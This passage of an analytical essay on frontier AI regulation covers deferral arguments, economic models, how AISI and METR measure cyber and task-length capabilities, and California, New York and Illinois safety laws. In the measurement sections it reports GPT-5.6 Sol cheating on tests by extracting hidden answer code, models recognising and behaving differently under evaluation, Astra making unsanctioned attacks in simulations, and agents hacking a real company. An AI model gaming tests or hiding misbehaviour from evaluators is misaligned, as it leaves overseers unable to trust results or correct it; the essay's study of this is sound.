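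The companies that regulation would affect also pay for much of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the twenty organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues found that an article calling for a high evidentiary standard had not disclosed company ties held by five of its seventeen authors. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and several company founders. In October 2024 a note was added to the article saying that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

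Tobacco is the main historical precedent. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress it should take no action without reasonably positive evidence. Casper and colleagues print his words next to Lofgren's letter and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and ask readers to guess which is which. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign of delay, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

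The comparison shows how an industry can misuse calls for evidence, but it doesn't show that Newsom or the seventeen researchers were doing so. The doctor was asking for evidence that largely existed, since the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. In 2024, by contrast, much of the evidence about AI catastrophes consisted of predictions about future models. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who wants evidence-based policy as a single group, and accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules.

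Casper and colleagues' more practical complaint is that calls to wait often don't say when the waiting would end. The seventeen researchers set four milestones, including a taxonomy of AI risks and research on the marginal risk of each. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody could tell when these had been met, and that a large public database of AI risks had arguably met the taxonomy milestone before the article appeared. A government that sets a high standard of proof should at least be able to say what result would meet it.

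### A toy calculation

A simple calculation shows how the arguments relate. The numbers are invented, and the units could be billions of pounds. A government can immediately adopt a rule that costs *R* and prevents all the harm. Or it can wait, test the technology and adopt the same rule only if the test finds a serious risk.

- Cost of acting now = *R*
- Cost of waiting = *pD* + [*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*]*R* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L*

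Here *p* is the chance that the risk is serious, and *D* is the harm that a serious risk causes during the wait. The test detects a serious risk with probability *h* and gives a false alarm about a harmless technology with probability *f*. *L* is the later harm if the test misses a serious risk. The middle term is the cost of the rule multiplied by the chance that the government eventually adopts it.

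Suppose *p* = 0.2, *R* = 10, *D* = 5, *L* = 100, *h* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1. The expected harm during the wait is 1, the expected cost of a later rule is 2.4 and the expected harm from a missed risk is 4. These add up to 7.4, so waiting is better than acting now at a cost of 10.

| Case | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 10 | 7.4 | Wait |
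| Test detects only 60% of serious risks | 10 | 11 | Act |
| Harm during the wait is 25 | 10 | 11.4 | Act |

With the other numbers unchanged, waiting is cheaper only if the test detects more than about 66% of serious risks. It also stops being cheaper if the chance of a serious risk rises above about 28%. People who disagree about that chance can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either side making a mistake.

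The calculation assumes that a later rule works as well as an early one, which favours waiting. If a rule adopted after a positive test prevented only 80% of the later harm, waiting would lead to a loss of 10.6, more than acting now. But the calculation also assumes that the early rule is perfect, which supporters of deferral would dispute. If the early rule prevented only 80% of the harm and the later rule prevented all of it, acting now would lead to a loss of 14.2, far more than waiting.

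A process rule could make waiting the better choice. Suppose the test detects only 60% of serious risks because developers withhold information, and a reporting duty costing 1 raises this to 80%. Imposing the duty now and waiting on the detailed rule would have a total cost of 8.4, compared with 11 for waiting without the duty and 10 for adopting the detailed rule immediately. The benefit depends entirely on how much the duty improves the test, and the quality of real tests for frontier risks is disputed.

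### What the economic models recommend

Economists have studied similar choices in more detail, but they have mostly modeled how quickly society should adopt or develop a risky technology, which is a different question from how quickly it should pass laws.

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some sectors won't be able to switch back. The damage increases with the technology's power. Society learns by waiting, since every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

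In the model, a sector should switch when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with a disastrous technology. The yearly chance of such a loss is the product of three numbers. In the paper's example, these are initially a 20% estimated probability that a disaster will ever come, a 5% yearly rate at which it would arrive, and a 50% chance that the sector can't switch back, which gives 0.5% a year. Under the paper's rule for updating beliefs, twenty years without a disaster would reduce the 20% to about 8%, and forty years to about 3%.

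The best policy is therefore to adopt slowly at first and speed up later. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage also grows faster, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The result reverses for sectors in which the damage is smaller than the technology's output. The 40- and 60-year figures depend on rough guesses, so they don't show how long AI adoption should take.

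In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A government can improve on this by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leaving the others free. Acemoglu and Lensman see this as some support for the EU's practice of regulating uses according to risk. But they assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed however widely companies use the technology. Gans instead assumes that society learns by using the technology, and finds that this can justify faster adoption if society can reverse course.

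Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, add disagreement about the risks. In their two-period model, a single developer, who is more optimistic than the rest of society, can release a product to everyone or first test it on a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to produce useful information, but it also exposes more people to harm.

Taxes on harm don't solve the problem, because the regulator can't observe how optimistic the developer is. Suppose society expects a product to cause £100 million of harm, the developer expects £20 million, and the tax equals whatever harm occurs. The developer plans for a bill of £20 million and may release a product that the regulator would have held back. The regulator could correct for this with a higher tax only if it knew how much harm the developer expected.

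Guerreiro and colleagues find that a regulator can reach the best outcome in two steps. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a limited test, and then uses the results to approve a wider release or withdraw the product. An earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was sufficient, but that mandatory testing combined with liability came close if tests were cheap.

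The newer paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example of limited testing. But the plan depends on being able to withdraw the product, so it wouldn't work for an open-weight model. A short test may also miss harms that develop slowly. The paper's model allows for this by treating short-run effects as an imperfect guide to long-run ones.

In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) assume that the regulator knows even less. The developer learns privately as it builds the technology, wants to take it further than society would like, and can't undo what it has developed. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how quickly, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result.

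That policy is a fixed fee followed by a hard limit on development. Below the limit, further development brings no extra tax, so a developer that discovers bad news has every reason to stop. At the limit it must stop, however optimistic it has become. The limit protects against false confidence when disasters are rare but extreme. Each year without a disaster makes the developer slightly more hopeful, and it may keep going on evidence that wouldn't persuade the regulator. A steady tax on development can fail very badly in this situation. If the regulator is also learning, it should move the limit as its own beliefs change.

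In their 2026 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that people can learn both by developing a technology and by waiting. Development produces information but may be impossible to reverse, and waiting postpones the benefits. In this model, the policy with the best guaranteed outcome is a speed limit, which caps how far the developer can go in each period and changes as information arrives. It is also the only policy of this kind that the regulator would always have a reason to stick to later. A developer that goes slower than the limit does not harm society in the model, because it keeps the option of stopping if bad news arrives.

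Koh and Sanguanmoo also wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because people had learned a great deal from continued development without it causing significant harm. They published this judgment a month before OpenAI's agents carried out their hack. They may be right about the letter, but their own 2024 paper explains why a period without significant harm can be poor evidence of safety.

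These models support deferral less than the phrase "wait and learn" suggests. In all of them, the case is for slowing the technology, and the regulator already has the power to restrict it while everyone learns. None supports leaving powerful systems unrestricted while legislators gather evidence. A supporter of deferral can fairly reply that the models omit much of what makes early regulation risky, such as badly drafted laws and officials who choose the wrong thing to measure. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where a speed limit should be, who should set it or how to enforce it. A regulator could adjust such a limit sensibly only if its tests showed what each new AI system could do.

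## How well frontier risks can be measured

A government that waits for evidence before limiting frontier models needs tests to determine when it has enough. No single test can do this, because a model's danger depends on whether it can do a harmful task, whether it helps a person do the task, whether this happens in practice, and how much harm follows. For example, a model might complete a network attack in a laboratory without any criminal using it against a hospital.

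| Question | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model do the task? | Capability evaluation, such as an attack on a simulated network | The test is usually simpler than the real task |
| Does it help a person do it? | Randomised trial that gives the model to some people and not others | Trials are slow, and small ones miss moderate effects |
| Does this happen in the world? | Incident reports, investigations and monitoring of use | Criminals hide what they do, and companies may keep quiet |
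| How much harm follows? | Records of losses, or scenarios for disasters that have never happened | Nobody observes what would have happened without AI |

All four matter for a model's marginal risk. A simple formula for expected harm is:

- Expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from each success

Marginal risk is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. In an invented example, criminals without AI attempt an attack 100 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs £10 million, so the expected harm is £20 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 3% and attracts new criminals, who bring the total to 150 attempts, the harm rises to £45 million and the marginal risk is £25 million. A trial that measured only the success rate would miss the extra attempts and give a marginal risk of £10 million.

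Marginal risk can also be negative. If defenders used the same model to repair their systems and the success rate fell to 1%, those 150 attempts would cost £15 million, less than before.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The clearest measurements concern hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

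In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also finished a second exercise, "Cooling Tower", which the April version had never finished.

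Ten attempts can be enough to show that a model can do something, because one genuine success proves it, but they are too few to measure how often it succeeds. By the usual 95% standard, three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate of about 26% to 88%. The newer version may therefore be twice as reliable as the old one or hardly better. This test could support a rule for any model that can finish the attack, but a rule with a 50% limit on the success rate would need many more attempts.

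The results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. AISI gave each model up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. Its score is therefore better read as a minimum estimate of its ability.

Real networks are also harder to attack than AISI's test networks, which had no active defenders or defensive software and didn't penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

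Tests on real software narrow this gap a little. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which the security lab Irregular produced in cooperation with OpenAI, used challenges built from real systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and that neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

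However, in a separate assessment by OpenAI, Astra built a working exploit against a hardened kernel (the core of an operating system) within 12 hours. The exploit gave greater powers to an attacker already inside the machine, so the two findings are compatible. But a regulator would need to know which kind of defence a test included before relying on the word "hardened".

### Measuring ability in hours

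Lists of solved challenges are hard to compare over time because testers replace the challenges as models improve. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long a human takes to do a task that the model is expected to complete with 50% probability. The model itself may finish much faster.

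METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model on each task six times and fits a curve that relates success to human time. In a simple form, the curve is:

- Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model should succeed at 20% of eight-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is half an hour.

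These percentages are averages over many tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Finding out whether it could perform a particular attack would still require testing it on that attack.

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks which the model often fails. METR (2026) reports that 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite took people at least eight hours. Only five were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder. If a model completes most of the long tasks, there is little data on where its success rate begins to fall, and one task's result can move the estimate by many hours. METR therefore warns that estimates above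 16 hours from this suite are unreliable.

The human times are uncertain too. In a March analysis, METR (2026) suggested that correcting errors in these times might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a cut of 60% or no cut. METR's testers also start each task without much background. Someone who already knows the software would often need less time, so a ten-hour task in the suite may take a company's own engineer less than ten hours.

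AISI uses the same method for short hacking exercises, measuring the time horizon at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. If a law set a limit at eight times the current horizon, models would reach it in two years on the November estimate but in only about 14 months on the February one.

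AISI can't yet tell whether the two newer models began a faster trend. Only six of its exercises take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the number allowed in the simulated network attack. Without the cap, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The cap lets AISI compare models, but the results understate what the newest ones can do.

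The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans may not always bring the same increase in difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. He found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A fast doubling time on tasks of 2 to 30 minutes would be a poor basis for predicting progress on longer tasks.

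Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. In follow-up research, METR (2026) found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. A legislator therefore can't apply a horizon measured on programming tasks to laboratory biology.

### Three answers for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different time horizons from the same runs. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

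| How METR scored the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the suite's reliable range |

A law that imposed duties at a horizon of 40 hours would not have covered this model under the standard method, but would have under either of the others. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable if the aim is to measure honest programming. But someone worried about hacking may care a great deal that a model can find and extract hidden code. The scoring rule therefore has to fit the risk being measured, and testers need to choose it before they see the results.

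METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, using the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI. That may well have been right, but it was an expert judgment based partly on the developer's own numbers. The difficulty extends beyond one model and one tester, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

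METR published new results in November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

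The longer tasks let the suite measure more capable models, but METR had to estimate how long people would take on some of them, and a computer can't check whether a research idea is good. A regulator using these more realistic tasks would have to rely on the opinion of a few experts, which is less precise than a score on a narrow task.

### Do novices do better with AI?

Human experts scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions, and frontier models have since far surpassed PhD-level expertise in biology. But AISI warns that knowledge alone doesn't amount to the support a PhD researcher gives in a laboratory. For example, a beginner may read the right instructions and still contaminate the sample.

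The most direct evidence on this comes from a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work either with AI models or with the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

The trial by Hong and colleagues gave no sign that the AI models let most beginners complete the work. But it had too few successes to reliably detect a smaller change that would still matter. It had about 77 people in each group, and by a standard calculation it would have needed about 320 to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

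They also pooled the results of the individual tasks, which novices completed more often than the whole sequence. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The analysis was post hoc, so it deserves less weight than one the researchers had committed to in advance.

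A government therefore can't cite the trial to show that AI does or doesn't give novices a material advantage. The result also depends on who takes part. A trained biologist might benefit more than a novice because she can recognise a good suggestion, or less because she already knows the answer. No ethical trial could follow participants through every step of making and using a weapon.

The trial also used models from mid-2025. Newer models may give better advice, and people may have become better at using them. Repeating the trial with current models and more participants would help, but such a trial takes months, so the models would again be old by the time the results appeared.

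### From test results to events

The 2026 International AI Safety Report uses the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that a system's pre-release test results may not predict its usefulness or risk in real use. The best recent data on this gap come from the use of AI in AI research, because developers have begun to publish figures from their own work. The risk in this area is that AI systems speed up the development of more powerful ones until people can no longer supervise the process.

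OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated in November that the company's agents independently completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

Even METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon was over 11 hours, but on OpenAI's real tasks, agents still failed slightly more than half the time at two to four hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. Part of the difference could come from the human completion times, though, since OpenAI's researchers know their own projects and METR's testers start without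 that background. The comparison is better evidence against converting benchmark hours into working hours than against rapid improvement in models, since OpenAI's own success rates roughly doubled in seven months.

METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Employees using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. The two figures measure different things, but the large gap between them is a reason not to treat employees' impressions as a measure of the company's progress.

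Outsiders can't check the main result. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it considered the information proprietary. That may be a fair commercial reason, but a legislature would find it hard to base a binding limit on evidence it couldn't examine.

Misuse is even harder to count. A developer's logs record what a customer asked for but not always what the customer did next, and nobody keeps central logs for a downloaded model. The victim of a hack may never learn that the attacker used AI. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July proved that agents can break into a real company, but one event isn't enough to estimate how often such attacks will happen.

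The cost of a cyberattack is easier to record, because companies know what they paid to restore their computers. It is harder to decide how much of that cost to attribute to AI, since a criminal might have succeeded with older tools. There are no losses to count for a biological catastrophe, and a period without one is weak evidence of how likely one is. If the chance of such an attack were 0.1% each year, there would still be about a 90% chance of a century without one. Estimates of the harm therefore depend heavily on assumptions about the attacker, the disease and the response.

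### When a model recognises a test

Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. The International AI Safety Report warns that this has become more common and could leave dangerous capabilities undetected. Failed tests are therefore harder to interpret than successful ones. A model that fails to complete a network attack may lack the ability or may have held back, whereas one that completes the attack can do so whether or not it knew about the test.

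In the earlier toy calculation, a clean result lowers the chance of serious risk from 20% to about 5%. If recognition reduces the detection rate from 80% to 60%, a clean result lowers that chance only to 10%.

A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines tests of behaviour more than tests of ability, because behaviour tests are meant to find out what a model does when it thinks nobody is checking. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The company acknowledges that awareness of testing limits what can be concluded from its results. In September, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results can be correct, since the tests covered different situations, but a regulator could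 not determine from either alone whether Astra, the newer model, was safer to release.

Testers can make exercises more realistic and read the model's reasoning for signs that it has noticed it is being tested. OpenAI, for instance, gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning. METR was reassured that the model's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had reported incidents, because this suggested that the company would catch worse behaviour too. But METR also wrote that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. A conventional test before release can't distinguish good behaviour from successful concealment, and METR thinks that doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

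### Which measurements could support a rule

Among frontier risks, the evidence is strongest for autonomous attacks on weakly defended networks. The test for this ability is repeatable, success is easy to verify, and more than one model has completed it. This evidence is enough to support a rule requiring developers to run such tests and add safeguards when a model succeeds, but not to set an exact limit for attacks on well-defended systems or predict how many real attacks will result from a model with a given score.

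Governments can measure how accurately models answer biology questions much better than how much models would help someone carry out a biological attack. A limit that depended on proof of that help could not yet be based on a firm number. Someone who thinks the possible harm is extreme could still support safeguards based on question-answering tests, but the argument would rest on the severity of the harm rather than a measured effect. Supporters of deferral can fairly object that these safeguards might restrict useful scientific advice without preventing an attack.

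Measurements of AI's contribution to AI research show whether that contribution is rising or falling more reliably than they show how large it is now. They make a stronger case for requiring companies to report their data than for setting a limit in hours. Tests of whether a model will stay within its instructions are even less reliable. They can justify action when a model does badly, but good results aren't yet enough to justify removing a safeguard.

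A finding that a model can do something usually lasts longer than a finding that it can't. AISI's April result for "Cooling Tower" was out of date by May, when a newer version of the same model finished the exercise. Better software or a larger computing budget can have the same effect without a change to the model. A negative result therefore needs to include the date, the model version and the computing budget.

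Results for closed models also help predict what open-weight models will soon be able to do. AISI found that recent open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. If that gap holds, a government that relies on a developer to restrict access to a dangerous capability may have about half a year before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

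## Rules that produce evidence

A government can postpone detailed limits on frontier models until the tests improve and still require information immediately. Casper and colleagues defend this position by distinguishing substantive regulation, such as a ban, from process regulation, such as a reporting duty. A poor understanding of the risks may justify postponing substantive regulation, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation.

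A government that doesn't know what score on a biology test would indicate a dangerous AI model can't sensibly cap the score, but it can require the developer to run the test and report the result. Without that requirement, the government may know no more in a year than it does now.

The argument depends on process rules being much less burdensome than limits, and on their producing information that the government wouldn't otherwise get. These conditions can conflict, because a duty is least burdensome when developers already do what it requires, but then it also adds the least information.

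### Fifteen proposals

Casper and colleagues propose fifteen objectives, none of them tied to a particular risk. The table groups them by what they would produce.

| Purpose | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Public expertise | A government institute that studies risks, tests systems and recommends good practice |
| Basic facts | Registration of frontier systems; documents on their intended uses and behaviour; documents on the computing behind them |
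| The developer's own work on risk | Internal risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; a description of security measures; shutdown procedures |
| Outside review | Risk assessments by an independent body, which reports its access, methods and findings |
| Evidence from use | Monitoring reports; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Accountability | Publication of the documents, with redactions; a power for courts to compare one developer's documents with those of its peers; protection for whistleblowers |

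Most of these rules require only documents. Registration would also cover systems that a developer uses internally and never releases, which matters because some of the worst frontier risks could arise inside the developer's lab.

The least familiar proposal would have courts compare developers. If a model caused harm, a court could compare its developer's tests and records with those of rivals, and a company that had skipped a test everyone else ran would look careless. Casper and colleagues think the threat of this comparison would push developers towards the best existing practice. They cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 American case, to explain why companies avoid recording dangers. A duty to record dangers would remove the advantage companies gain by leaving them out.

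Comparison in court can also turn a rule about documents into a rule about safety measures. Once judges treat common practice as the standard, a developer that departs from it may have to pay damages. Critics of process rules worry about this kind of slippery slope. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter regulation would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers to adopt it, and that a democratic society shouldn't need protection from information about what it is consuming. That is a good answer about legislation but a weaker one about liability, since a court can change what developers have to do without anyone voting on it.

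In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions against the list. The EU met nine of the objectives fully and five partly. The UK, Canada and the United States had only an institute, though US federal proposals would have partly covered registration and computing. None of the seven fully required independent risk assessments, and none gave courts the power of comparison.

The entry for the United States in that comparison is now a poor guide to what developers have to do there. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that cover much of the list, including risk assessments and incident reports. None of the three states requires developers to disclose how much computing they use.

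### Where the two camps now agree

The seventeen researchers who had asked for strong evidence before any "highly committal" policy published a new article in July 2025, with three new co-authors. It disclosed company ties, and its proposals were much more specific than the four milestones of 2024. The researchers still wanted policy to rest on credible evidence and focus on marginal risk, but they wrote that policymakers should not remain idle while evidence is limited, because policy can help produce it.

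They recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices to the public and officials. They wanted governments to encourage testing by developers and outsiders before release, and to monitor harm afterwards. They also wanted legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. Researchers usually have to try to break a model's safeguards to find out how easily they fail, and many developers' terms of service forbid this.

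This is close to what Casper and colleagues had proposed five months earlier. People in either camp could support a law requiring developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The two camps still differ on how firm the duties should be and who should have them. Casper and colleagues would let governments require an independent risk assessment, while the researchers speak of incentives for testing before release. The researchers are also warier of compute thresholds and want each law to specify how its criteria will change.

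The researchers also put more weight on defences outside the AI industry. A company that sells the materials needed to make a virus can check its customers, and better software security stops some attacks whether or not the attacker used AI. None of the fifteen proposals includes such defences. They would be a useful addition because a government can improve them without first settling how much a model adds to the risk.

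### California's Senate Bill 53

California's legislature came to a similar position after the veto of SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls that bill a stricter predecessor of SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to start with transparency and build the evidence that future regulation will need.

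The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. That figure includes affiliated companies' revenue, so a developer can't avoid these duties by moving its training into a small subsidiary.

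A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects the model's weights from theft and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally. The developer must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played in them. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

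These rules concern *catastrophic risk*, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Ms Smith's rejection would fall far outside this definition even if thousands of applicants were treated the same way.

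Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of incident involve death, injury or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

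The list leaves out many near misses. Suppose a company's agents broke into another firm's network, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, but injured nobody and did limited damage. The developer might have to report the break-in only if the agents had also deceived the developer in this way. A regulator that wants to learn from small failures before a large one would need a broader definition.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. A developer can't punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger, and a large developer must give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally, with monthly updates on its investigation. These protections could reveal problems that never appear in published documents. But an engineer in another department who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

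### What New York and Illinois added

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed a negotiated amendment in March 2026. Illinois followed in July with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the three laws have nearly identical definitions and that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard, which OpenAI calls "reverse federalism".

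In December 2026, only the Californian law applied. The main differences are in the timing, the outside checks and the penalties.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
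| What large developers publish | Safety framework; risk summaries with each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the yearly audit |
| Deadline for critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| What large developers report privately | Risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same |
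| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. California allows 15 days from discovery, and a company might argue that it hasn't discovered an incident until it completes its own investigation. New York's wording leaves less room for that argument.

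New York also requires a large developer to file a statement identifying its main owners and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The developer must renew the statement every two years, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme at the developers' expense, and it may consider adding reporting requirements as it learns what it needs. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the main definitions in that state's law, which it must do every year from January 2027. However, New York's act has no whistleblower section and doesn't allow private individuals to sue over violations.

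Illinois is the only one of the three to require outside audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the act has stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting and bars local governments from regulating AI. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the figures for the act's penalties.

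The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor does not have to decide whether the model is safe or whether the developer's definition of danger is sensible, so a developer with a weak framework could still receive an excellent report.

The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published, although the developer may ban note-taking and require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises. The developer then sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Officials and the public will therefore often have to trust the auditor's judgment of material they haven't seen. This is still better than trusting the developer, provided the auditor is competent and willing to criticize the company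 that pays it.

### Who may act as an auditor

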